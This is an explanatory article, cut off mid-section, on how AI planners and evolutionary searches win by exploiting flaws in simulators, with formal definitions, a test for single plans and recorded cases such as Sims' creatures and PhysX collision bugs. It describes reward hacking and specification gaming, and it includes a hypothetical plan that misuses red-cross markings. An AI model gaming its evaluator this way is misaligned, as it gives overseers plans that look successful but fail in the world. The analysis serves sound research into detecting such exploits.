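# Detecting when an AI planner wins by exploiting flaws in its simulator

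## Planners, simulators and plans judged in simulation

A planner is a system that searches for a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that scores well against a stated goal. Engineers use planners to make robots walk, play video games and propose moves to military staffs. A planner usually searches in a simulator rather than the real world. A simulator can be any model that gives the consequences of an action, such as a program that computes how solid bodies move and collide, the code of a video game, the rules of a wargame, or a neural network trained on recordings.

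No simulator matches the world everywhere. A planner that tries thousands or millions of alternatives may find a plan that scores very well only because of a mismatch, and it will then return that plan even though it fails when carried out. Anyone who intends to act on the plan has to distinguish such a win from a real one. Robotics researchers, game developers and wargame designers have all met this problem, though they use simulators for different reasons.

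### States, actions and returns

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a parcel to a shelf. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and whether it still has the parcel. An *action* is a command the robot can carry out, such as turning left. The *transition model* takes a state and an action and gives the next state, or the probabilities of several next states if chance plays a part. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step so that a higher total means a better run. In this example, the robot gains 20 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point for every second on the way. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a plan is the simpler case of a fixed sequence of actions.

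The *return* is the total reward from one run. Two runs of the same policy can have different returns, because of chance, so a planner usually tries to maximise the expected return, J, which is the average over all the runs that could happen, weighted by their probability. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

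J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For the parcel, take γ to be 1.

The robot has two routes. The corridor takes 10 seconds and always succeeds, so its J is 20 − 10 = 10. The ramp takes 6 seconds, but the robot may slip halfway up, after 3 seconds, and drop the parcel, which ends the run. If p is the chance of slipping, J for the ramp is 14(1 − p) − 3p, or 14 − 17p. In the simulator p is 0.1, so the ramp scores 12.3 and the planner chooses it. The real ramp is dustier than the programmer assumed, so p is actually 0.4 and the ramp scores 7.2, less than the corridor. One wrong number in the transition model has reversed the order of the two routes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of exploitation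 on this kind of reversal.

The 5.1 points between 12.3 and 7.2 are the *reality gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the world, whatever the cause. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), instead uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in score. It also notes that a policy can transfer well from a simulator that is far from exact. The corridor policy, for example, has no reality gap because it never touches the ramp, so the simulator's error about the ramp doesn't affect it.

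### How planners search

In reinforcement learning, a program runs a policy that at first acts more or less at random, shifts it towards the actions that led to high reward, and runs it again. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, trained a policy this way to command a "Red" force of aircraft against "Blue" armour advancing on two bridges. At each ten-second step, a Red unit could move to a neighbouring two-kilometre cell or use its weapon. Red earned points for destroying Blue units and lost a small amount for every step that passed. After 17,587 complete runs, the trained policy won 91% of the time against a superior Blue force. All of those wins took place in one simulator, which does not model morale, fatigue, maintenance, fuel or food. Its developers intend it for use alongside a richer simulator.

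Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores the copies and discards the worst. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, used it to choose where a mechanised battalion should put its platoons before an attack. With 14 possible locations and 16 platoons, there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ placements, far too many to try. Their program starts with 256 placements spread evenly across the possibilities. It then creates new ones by moving single platoons or combining two good placements. Each time it adds a placement to the population, it removes the worst one. With ten platoons, it simulates about 4,500 of the roughly 290 billion possible placements.

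A language model can write a plan directly from a mission description, without a simulator. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IFPV* why this is not enough for military planning. General-purpose language models understand weapon ranges, ammunition limits and terrain geometry poorly, so they can produce orders that read well but that no vehicle could execute. In the *IFPV* system, one language-model agent explores routes, another assesses the situation, and a third writes the orders. The system checks the orders against hard constraints, then runs those that pass in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts the attackers' movements and reacts. Mission success, again measured in the simulator, was 19.4% better than with a plan that a language model wrote in one step.

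These methods use the simulator to very different degrees. The air-combat policy of Chance and colleagues took 40 million training steps, and the simulator's response shaped every adjustment. The Swedish search used a few thousand simulated battles. A language model that writes three drafts and has a simulator pick the best has only three chances to benefit from a simulator error, so it would probably exploit fewer of them. That advantage shrinks if the model repeatedly revises its drafts using the simulator's scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind evolutionary search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the better programs in a population and an automatic evaluator scores the results. A planner built this way optimizes against its evaluator as hard as any other planner.

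### Kinds of simulator and what they leave out

A physics engine computes motion from mechanical laws. It stores the position, speed and mass of each body, works out the forces, and repeatedly moves everything forward by a fraction of a second. Most engines for robotics treat bodies as perfectly rigid. They replace real contact, in which materials deform and friction changes with speed, with simplifications that take less computation, such as contact at single points. Aljalbout and colleagues list further omissions. Few simulators include the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces the force a motor can deliver. Wear is another omission, and simulated people, where there are any, tend to follow set patterns of movement.

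The size of the resulting errors depends on what is moving. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used motion-capture cameras to film about 1,560 real experiments, including bouncing balls, swinging pendulums, cloth and foam, and rebuilt a selection of them in three current engines, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. No engine was accurate in every case. The largest errors occurred in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of soft solids. The researchers supplied measured physical properties but otherwise left the engines on their default settings, so an engineer who tuned one to a particular task might well get more accurate results.

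Game engines also compute physics, but to a different standard. According to *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025), the solvers in Unreal Engine and Havok excel at real-time destruction and particle effects, but their makers did not optimise them for precise joint behaviour. The line between the two families is blurry because some robotics software began in entertainment. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), early engines such as ODE, Bullet and PhysX mainly served animation and games, and prioritised plausible-looking motion over accurate contact. PhysX now computes the rigid-body physics in Isaac Sim. Game engines also have many rules unrelated to physics, such as how much damage a hit does or how quickly a factory produces tanks, and designers simply chose those numbers.

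A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network that learns from examples to predict the next state, without anyone writing down the laws it should follow. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on such models, describes them as sampling likely continuations of what they have seen, whereas a physics engine solves equations of motion. Learned simulators are also hard to inspect. Of the 163 papers that built a model, only 6 offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model was running. An engineer who doubts a physics engine's result can look up the mass of a simulated box, but most learned simulators don't provide such values.

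Wargames have a much older kind of transition model. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) uses the wargaming scholar Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no actual forces, in which the players' decisions affect the course of events and events affect the players in turn. Deciding what each move achieves is called adjudication, and *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces its main forms. Rigid adjudication uses tables and dice, as the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* did in the 1820s. In free adjudication, umpires rule from professional judgement, as many did by the 1870s because they found the rules too slow for real operations. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the result in the table and lets the chief umpire overrule it.

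A rigid wargame leaves out whatever its rulebook leaves out. The Swedish battalion planner uses this kind of wargame, with simulated battles that follow loss tables from the US Army school at Fort Leavenworth. Schubert and colleagues ignore terrain and weather, have every Blue unit drive at 30 km/h, and keep the Red platoons on their assigned roads however the fighting goes. A placement of Blue units could score well there only because Red never changes route to avoid it. A human umpire who is free to use their own judgment can consider the weather and anything else that comes to mind, but also brings in personal biases.

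Language models have recently begun to act as wargame umpires. Before then, software could run only wargames with numerical rules. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which players may attempt anything they can put into words, and a language model can decide what happens. No fixed rule then determines the result of an action, so the same action can get different rulings. Epstein measured this variation on 378 player actions from nine games by keeping the dice rolls the same and asking the same model to rule again. The outcome changed between success and failure for 3 to 6% of actions when the model could adjust a target number from the rulebook, and for 14 to 16% when it set the target alone. The experiment measured only whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct.

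### Why people test plans in simulation, and what they want from it

Without a simulator, a robot has to practice on the physical machine. Learning to walk steadily on two legs typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) equates to months of continuous operation. During that time the robot keeps falling and wearing out its joints, and someone has to stand by to set it up again. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid walking policy in 15 minutes by running thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a single graphics card (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*). Simulation also avoids the danger of trying untested controllers on real machines, which matters as much as speed. The documentation of MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research, lists assessing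 control strategies before they are deployed on physical systems as one use of simulation.

Military planners have even stronger reasons to use simulators, since they can't fight a real war repeatedly to compare opening moves. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) listed what they needed from a simulator to train an artificial commander at the US Army Research Laboratory. It had to run faster than real time and in many copies at once, accept commands from a program, vary its conditions at random, and represent features of real combat such as terrain, visibility and weapon ranges. They found no simulator that met every requirement, and for one of their two case studies they adapted the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. A planner needs a very large number of runs, and detail slows each one, so people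 who build simulators for planners are always tempted to leave details out.

How much an omission matters depends on what the simulator is for. A robot must eventually work in the real world, so roboticists want a simulator that is accurate for whatever their policy will do. They can check this by running the policy on hardware, though doing so sometimes breaks the robot. Seo and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which roboticists train a policy in simulation, run it on the robot, see what goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again.

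If a computer player discovers that it can shoot through a certain wall in a game, it really does win that way, and the developer's objection is that the game is now less fun or less fair. Developers want physics that looks right and runs smoothly, and rules that hold up against inventive players. When an army uses the game to represent a real battlefield, the flaw matters for a different reason, because a plan that relies on shooting through the wall may not work in battle. Goecks and colleagues cite a RAND study that compared ten games with ten command-and-control tasks. It found the real tasks very different from many of the games, largely because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI players regularly exploit.

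Wargame designers mostly do not want a forecast. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who teach and run games at the US Naval War College, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that a wargame exists to show how people decide under pressure and with incomplete information, in a conflict that may never happen. They would use software to support umpires but leave the rulings to humans, because a computed result looks more exact than the guesses behind it, and because players who face an algorithm stop thinking about the enemy and try to "beat the machine". They have a stake in the argument, since critics have accused their institution of lagging behind in technology. Their concern about players also applies to AI planners, because an optimising planner is always trying to beat the machine, and the only enemy it can take into account is the one in the software.

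Their favourite piece of evidence is Admiral Nimitz's remark after the Second World War that the college's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The games had prepared officers well, but a tactic that nobody had put into them still came as a surprise.

A planner that takes its plan from such a model and offers it to a commander uses the wargame for a purpose its designers never said it could serve, and no hardware trial follows. Comparing the plan with a list of the simulator's known faults is not enough, because some faults may still be unknown. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about evolutionary search, reports that people running a simulation often learn of a bug only after the search has exploited it. Even if a plan has won thousands of times in simulation, other evidence is needed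 to show that it would work in reality.

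## What counts as exploiting a simulator flaw

A simulator error becomes dangerous when it changes which plan wins, as it did with the ramp and the corridor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalizes this idea and investigates whether a simulator can be imperfect without being exploitable.

### The formal definition

Suppose a planner must send a convoy of 20 trucks to a forward base, and its score is the number of trucks that arrive. The convoy can take the highway, which is long and open to ambush, or a shortcut through a river ford. In the simulator, an average of 16 trucks arrive by the highway and 19 by the ford, so the planner picks the ford. But the programmer gave the riverbed a surface that stays hard however many trucks cross it. The real riverbed turns to mud after the first few trucks, so only 11 arrive on average. The simulator's figure for the highway is correct.

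The definition compares two transition models that share the same states, actions and scoring rule. Call them S, for the simulator, and W, for the world, and write J(A; S) for the expected return of policy A under S. The two models are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies A and B such that

J(A; S) > J(B; S) and J(B; W) > J(A; W).

If A is the ford and B is the highway, the inequalities are 19 > 16 and 16 > 11, so the convoy simulator is exploitable.

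Only the order of the scores matters here, not the size of the errors. Suppose a second simulator scores the highway at 20 trucks and the ford at 15. Both figures are four trucks too high, but the planner still correctly picks the highway. A third simulator scores the highway at 13 and the ford at 14. Each figure is off by only three trucks, yet the planner now picks the wrong route. Researchers often judge learned simulators by how accurately they predict, and on that measure the third simulator would rate better than the second.

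### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

The convoy planner had two options. Most planners search far larger sets of policies, and for those the main theorem is discouraging. A policy may choose actions at random, so it can be described by the probability of each action in each state. The theorem covers any set that contains some policy and every policy with nearly the same probabilities. On such a set, two models are always exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

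Suppose, in a variation on the convoy example, that driving at night and leaving more space between trucks both save trucks, in the simulator and in the world. In the simulator, one extra notch of night driving saves one truck and one extra notch of spacing saves two. In the world, the night driving saves two and the spacing saves one. A plan with one more notch of spacing and one less of night driving therefore gains a truck in the simulator and loses one in the world. Both effects have the same direction in the simulator as in the world, but their relative sizes differ, which is enough to reverse the plan's result.

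The proof generalises this. At any policy, each model has a direction in which its score rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment raises one score and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions coincide throughout the set, the two models must rank all policies the same way. This follows because expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, and a pattern that holds for such ratios in one small region holds everywhere.

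Two models that rank policies differently must disagree somewhere, but the theorem also limits how they can disagree. A coarse simulator might give two routes the same score when one is slightly better in the world, yet never put the worse route ahead. Most engineers would happily accept such a simulator, but the theorem rules it out for large policy sets, except in the useless case where every policy gets the same score. The result also holds for the set of all policies that score within some fixed margin of the best, so looking only at good policies doesn't help.

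Even so, the result means less in practice than the paper's title suggests. The theorem shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists. The two may differ very little, and the planner may never choose either. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which is an approximation for anything that moves continuously.

### Recasting exploitation as reward hacking

A planner can also go wrong because of its scoring rule. The definition above is modelled on the one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). They hold the transition model fixed and compare the true scoring rule with the proxy that the planner optimises. The pair is hackable if some policy A beats another policy B under one rule and loses to it under the other.

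We can recast every case of exploitation as a case of hacking. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each count by the reward for that state and action, then summing, gives the policy's expected return. For the convoy, we can keep the real, muddy river and write a new scoring rule in which the reward for each state and action is the ford plan's visit count minus the highway plan's. This rule rewards trucks for being in the river and penalizes them for being on the highway, so the ford wins under it, although the highway wins under the true rule.

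The reverse isn't true, because some hackable pairs of scoring rules can't result from a simulator flaw. Suppose a mission lasts a fixed number of hours, and one rule gives a point for every hour of radio silence while another gives a point for every hour of transmitting. The two rules rank silence and transmitting in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But no mistake in simulating the river or the enemy could make transmitting score higher than silence under the first rule, because the score depends only on the action, not on its consequences.

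The recasting helps little with diagnosis, since it starts from two policies that someone already knows are ranked in the wrong order. It also doesn't settle whether to repair the scoring rule or the simulator. Rewriting the scoring rule to discourage fords would stop this mistake, but the simulated riverbed would still be wrong for the next plan that used it.

The mathematics of the two problems differs for small sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which makes eight policies. Each room is truly worth one point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen gives equal scores to some policies whose true scores differ, but it never reverses the order of two policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic does reverse some pairs. For example, it gives 1 point for cleaning the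 attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the true scores are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that for practically any finite set of policies, some proxy ranks them differently from the true scores without reversing any pair.

Simulators come with no such guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, another in neither, and the third in only one. All transition models rank these policies in the same order, so no simulator can rank them differently while avoiding a reversal. The example is harmless, since no simulator error could affect the choice of policy. It shows only that the result about scoring rules has no general counterpart for simulators, and the paper leaves open which finite sets of policies might have one. The convoy example shows that a planner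 can be unsafe even with only two plans to choose from.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

A weaker notion of exploitation excludes small reversals and allows a more positive result. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has opposite orders under the two models and the gap between the policies is larger than ε under both. In the convoy example, the gap is 3 trucks in the simulator and 5 in the world, so the models are ε-exploitable for any ε below 3.

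The theorem applies to tasks in which the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. It needs two more quantities. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the planner, so it is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The model error, δ, is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any outcome of a single step, taking the worst case over all states and actions. The models are not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, as long as

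1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

H is the safe horizon. Suppose a designer can tolerate reversals worth one step's maximum reward, so ε = 1, and the simulator's probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, so δ = 0.01. The square root is √400 = 20, and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. If δ falls to 0.0001, H rises to 101. The designer needs a simulator a hundred times more accurate to plan about nine times further ahead, because small errors accumulate over a long plan. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

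The formula's limit can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. One state gives a reward of one point per step, and the other is a dead end that gives no reward. One of two actions has a small risk of leading to the dead end, and which action is risky differs between the models. In most cases the reversals are smaller than the limit. For two pairs of three-state models with γ at 0.9, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52, while the largest that occur are 0.66 and 4.35.

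The value of δ depends on the single worst state. If a simulator is perfect except in one state, where it makes an impossible event certain, δ is 1 and the safe horizon drops to 1 + ε, barely more than one step. Bugs tend to be errors of this kind. A physics engine that always puts a wheel a millimetre from its true position also has a δ of 1, if the state description is fine enough to distinguish the two positions. Calculating δ also requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a battlefield. The formula explains why long plans carry more risk than short ones, but users will rarely be able to certify a real simulator with it.

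### A test for a single plan

Under the strict definition, nearly every simulator is exploitable, so calling one exploitable doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry out a particular plan. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) similarly argue that the pairwise definition of reward hacking is too strict for practical use. They instead compare one optimised policy with a *base policy*, which represents the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters, because otherwise it was never a reasonable stand-in. Hacking occurs if the optimised policy then earns less true reward than the base policy.

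In one of their experiments, a few autonomous cars influence the flow of traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is a short total commute. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes while the autonomous cars drive much as people do, but when a planner optimises average speed, commutes become longer than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the pairwise one.

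The same approach works for simulators. Choose a reference plan, such as the one the staff would have used without the planner. The planner's plan exploits a given simulator flaw if it meets three conditions:

1. It scores higher than the reference plan in the simulator.
2. It would score lower than the reference plan in the world.
3. When someone corrects the flaw and changes nothing else, it no longer scores higher than the reference plan in the simulator.

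The ford plan meets all three conditions when the highway plan is the reference. It beats the highway plan 19 to 16 in the simulator but loses 16 to 11 in the world, and its simulated score would fall to 12 if the programmer made the riverbed soften as trucks cross it.

The third condition identifies the cause. Suppose the ford had still scored 18 with the softer riverbed. The plan would still fail in the world, but the mud would not explain the failure, and the programmer would have to look for another cause, perhaps enemy artillery within range of the crossing that the simulator leaves out. Sometimes either of two flaws is enough to keep the ford ahead. Correcting them one at a time then leaves the advantage in place, so neither flaw seems responsible, and the advantage disappears only when the programmer corrects both together. The test should therefore allow "the flaw" to mean a combination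 of flaws.

The conditions also differ in how easy they are to check. The first requires only comparing two scores. The second requires a trial in the real world, which a roboticist can often arrange but a general usually can't. The third can be checked on a computer, but only if someone has found the flaw and knows how the corrected simulator should behave. If they are guessing at the correction, the result of the check is uncertain too.

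### Failures with other causes

In 1994 Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design virtual creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that he wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to gain extra distance. This is reward misspecification. The second condition fails because a real tower of blocks would also pick up speed as it fell. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement. Other creatures of his did exploit the simulator, by drawing free energy from numerical errors.

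New scoring rules can have their own loopholes. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some were tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. Even with an accurate model of the river, the convoy planner could do something similar by sending the trucks empty, if they travel faster that way, because its score is based on trucks and not cargo.

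One way to tell the two faults apart is to ask whether the simulated events would happen in the real world. If they would, but the designer dislikes them, the scoring rule is at fault. By this standard, one anecdote that the collection lists under misspecified scoring belongs with simulator flaws. A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point in space. It used a model of the forces between atoms that physicists had checked carefully. The physicists did want low energy, but their model gave the wrong energy for this impossible arrangement.

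A planner tampers with the scoring software when it changes how the score is produced or recorded instead of earning the score through events in the simulation. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a special case of reward hacking.

A *fragile* plan works only within a narrow range of conditions. Suppose the ford has a firm bed but is shallow enough to cross for only twenty minutes a day, and the simulator models both the tide and the convoy's likely delays correctly. If the ford scores better on average in the simulator, it also does better on average in the world, though a convoy that starts late could lose most of its trucks. A commander who can guarantee a punctual start may reasonably choose this ford, whereas punctuality would not help at the muddy one. If the simulator left out delays, however, the plan to use the firm ford could win because of that omission, and it would then count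 as exploitation.

A plan can be fragile even when no simulator is involved. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to tell two tones apart, testing the candidates on a real chip rather than in a simulator. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and on that chip, because it relied on quirks of the chip's manufacture. A high score can also be partly luck, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Researchers call this effect simulation optimisation bias.

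Some plans look like exploits but are not. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to help a six-legged robot recover quickly from injury. Before any damage occurred, the team ran a search in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. With five settings per foot, there were 15,625 combinations, and the search found gaits for about 13,000 of them. For the combination in which no foot ever touches the ground, which the team had thought was certainly impossible, the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

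*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* counts the elbow walk as a legitimate solution, and there is good evidence that the simulator was accurate. When Cully and colleagues used the collection of gaits to choose which to try on the physical robot, the undamaged robot reached a median speed of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. With damaged or missing legs, it usually found a workable gait in about a minute. Their method also treats every simulated score as a low-confidence guess until the robot has tried the gait. These trials support the simulator in general more than they support the elbow walk, because ordinary gaits never put the elbows on the ground and so would not reveal an error in how the simulated elbows grip. The strangeness of the elbow walk is not evidence either way, but a few seconds of it on the real robot would show whether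 the simulator was right.

### Harder cases

Some loopholes in a simulator also exist in the real world. Suppose the simulated enemy never fires on vehicles marked with a red cross, and the planner paints one on every supply truck. If the real enemy also held fire, which it might, the plan would succeed in the world, so it would not meet the second condition and would not count as exploiting a simulator flaw. The plan would still be unacceptable because the laws of war forbid it, and the remedy is to add that prohibition to the planner's constraints.

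A loophole of this sort may not last, because the enemy would probably start shooting at red crosses after one or two such convoys. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions the Lucas critique of 1976, a parallel argument in economics that a policy based on a model of people's past behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. The second condition therefore has to cover the whole period the plan will be in use. If the real enemy learns and the simulated one never does, the trick may be a sound plan for one convoy but an exploit if it is used for ten.

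When a game doesn't simulate anything else, its engine is the world, so the scores in the first two conditions are the same and no plan can meet both. But if the developer fixes a bug after a computer player has trained on the buggy version, the player's old strategy can meet all three conditions when judged against the corrected version, even if its moves are the same.

Some software, like a game, is tested in the same environment where it will run. Babak Hodjat, testing a system that evolves sets of logical rules, got a solution for routing signals that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring, but they checked every possible input and the solution was right each time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them. The solution was valid because the same engine would run the rules in use, although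 it might fail on an engine that used a different order.

The Interconnects newsletter essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* uses the label "sim=real" for digital tasks, such as banking and scheduling, in which a planner can train in the same environment where it will act. It argues that the gap between simulation and reality gives robots some protection, because many of the worst exploits stop working in the physical world. On digital tasks, those exploits still work. The absence of simulator exploitation is therefore little reassurance on these tasks, since exploiting a loophole in a banking system moves real money.

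A plan may also use a flaw and still be the right choice. In the convoy example, a third route might cross an old bridge whose weight limit is missing from the simulator, which predicts that 19 trucks will arrive. With the limit in place, the convoy has to cross more slowly, and 17 arrive, both in the corrected simulator and in the world. The flaw adds two trucks to the score, but the bridge still beats the highway, where 16 arrive. This plan has a reality gap but is not an exploit.

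The commander may instead have to choose between supplying the base and evacuating it. If the base needs 18 trucks of supplies to hold out, a plan that delivers 17 fails, even though it uses the best route available. Evacuation should then be the reference plan. The bridge plan beats evacuation in the uncorrected simulator, where the base seems likely to hold, but loses to it in the corrected simulator and in the world. With evacuation as the reference, the same bridge plan meets all three conditions.

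## Exploits found in robot simulators and video games

The muddy ford and the old bridge are invented examples, but researchers have recorded dozens of real exploits, mostly in simulated robots and video games. They could seldom test the winning behaviour in the real world, but with simulated physics there is rarely much doubt that it is an exploit, because it usually breaks a law of nature. The flaws behind these exploits include arithmetic errors, mistakes in the code for contact between bodies, missing constraints, bugs in game rules, and faults in the software around the simulator.

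### Numerical error

Karl Sims also evolved swimmers, some of which moved through the water at impossible speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* attributes this to the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion from forces. At the start of each time step, the program takes each body's velocity and the force on it, and treats both as constant until the next step. This is nearly true for slow movements but not for fast ones, where the error can add energy.

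For example, suppose a simulator models a 1-kilogram weight on a spring that pulls with 1 newton for every metre of stretch, using a time step of half a second. The weight starts at rest with the spring stretched by 1 metre, which stores 0.5 joules.

1. In the first step, the velocity is zero, so the weight stays where it is. Meanwhile the pull of 1 newton gives it a speed of 0.5 metres per second. The spring still stores 0.5 joules and the weight has gained 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, for a total of 0.625.
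2. In the second step, the weight moves 0.25 metres, so the stretch falls to 0.75 metres. The program still applies the pull for a stretch of 1 metre, and the speed rises to 1 metre per second. The spring now stores 0.281 joules and the weight has 0.5, for a total of 0.781.

A real spring without friction would keep the total energy at 0.5 joules. Here, every step multiplies it by 1 + h²k/m = 1.25, where h is the time step, k the spring's stiffness and m the mass. If the weight vibrated ten times as fast, the share of its energy that it gains per step would be a hundred times as large. Sims's swimmers had powered joints instead of springs, but quick back-and-forth movements can cause the same kind of error, and small, light parts can move the quickest. After Sims patched the simulator, the search found other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

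Coarse time steps are still in use. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a program that searches recorded motion for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. On Acrobot-v1, a standard reinforcement learning task with a simulated two-link pendulum, the program could not recover the energy at the default time step of 0.2, so the researchers had to recompute the motion with finer steps.

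Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the shapes of soft robots, built from small cells, in a simulator that set its time step automatically. To save computation, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which were assumed to be more stable. The search then favoured robots with only a few cells. With a long time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the next collision check. A cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks at most 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step, but up to 2 centimetres in a 20-millisecond step. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards, and the energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. The team set a larger minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed the formula for the time step.

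Computers also make errors with numbers that are too large. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design a controller for the system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the airframe, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the search program, so he began to suspect the simulator. The winning controllers braked so violently that the force was too large for the memory set aside for it, and the number rolled over to zero, like a car's odometer after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded no force and gave a perfect score. This gave Feldt the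 idea of using evolutionary search to find bugs in software.

### Contact and collision

Simulated bodies often overlap slightly when they touch. *DeVI* (2026) gives two reasons. Physics engines often compute collisions on shapes simpler than the ones on screen, and they find the contact forces by repeated approximation, stopping after a fixed number of rounds. The engine then has to push the bodies apart, and a push of the wrong size can add energy to the simulation.

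When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some of them knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. A similar problem came up during the development of *NERO*, a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve as the game runs. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles, but the robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

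Contact bugs can also work against a planner. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined robot policies on five simulated benchmarks, recording every physics step. In one run, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The researchers traced failures of this kind to the physics engine, PhysX. A fixed threshold in its collision code made it misjudge very small triangles, such as those in the basket's thin wall, and report overlaps between objects that were not touching. PhysX then removed the whole overlap in one step. The typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second to cover in 4 milliseconds. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA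 succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

The flaw hurt the policy here, so this isn't exploitation. But a planner told to throw the can as far as possible could have used the basket wall to launch it. The flaw may also have helped in some runs. On the five tasks where it was most common, 19 successful runs included a sudden ejection, and sometimes the can fell back into the basket. In a different benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stuck to an open gripper, which might let a policy carry things without learning to hold them.

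### Missing constraints

The best-known exploit of this kind comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three simulated agents in the MuJoCo physics engine. The arena contained walls, ramps and boxes that agents could move or lock in place. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team got points for using the objects.

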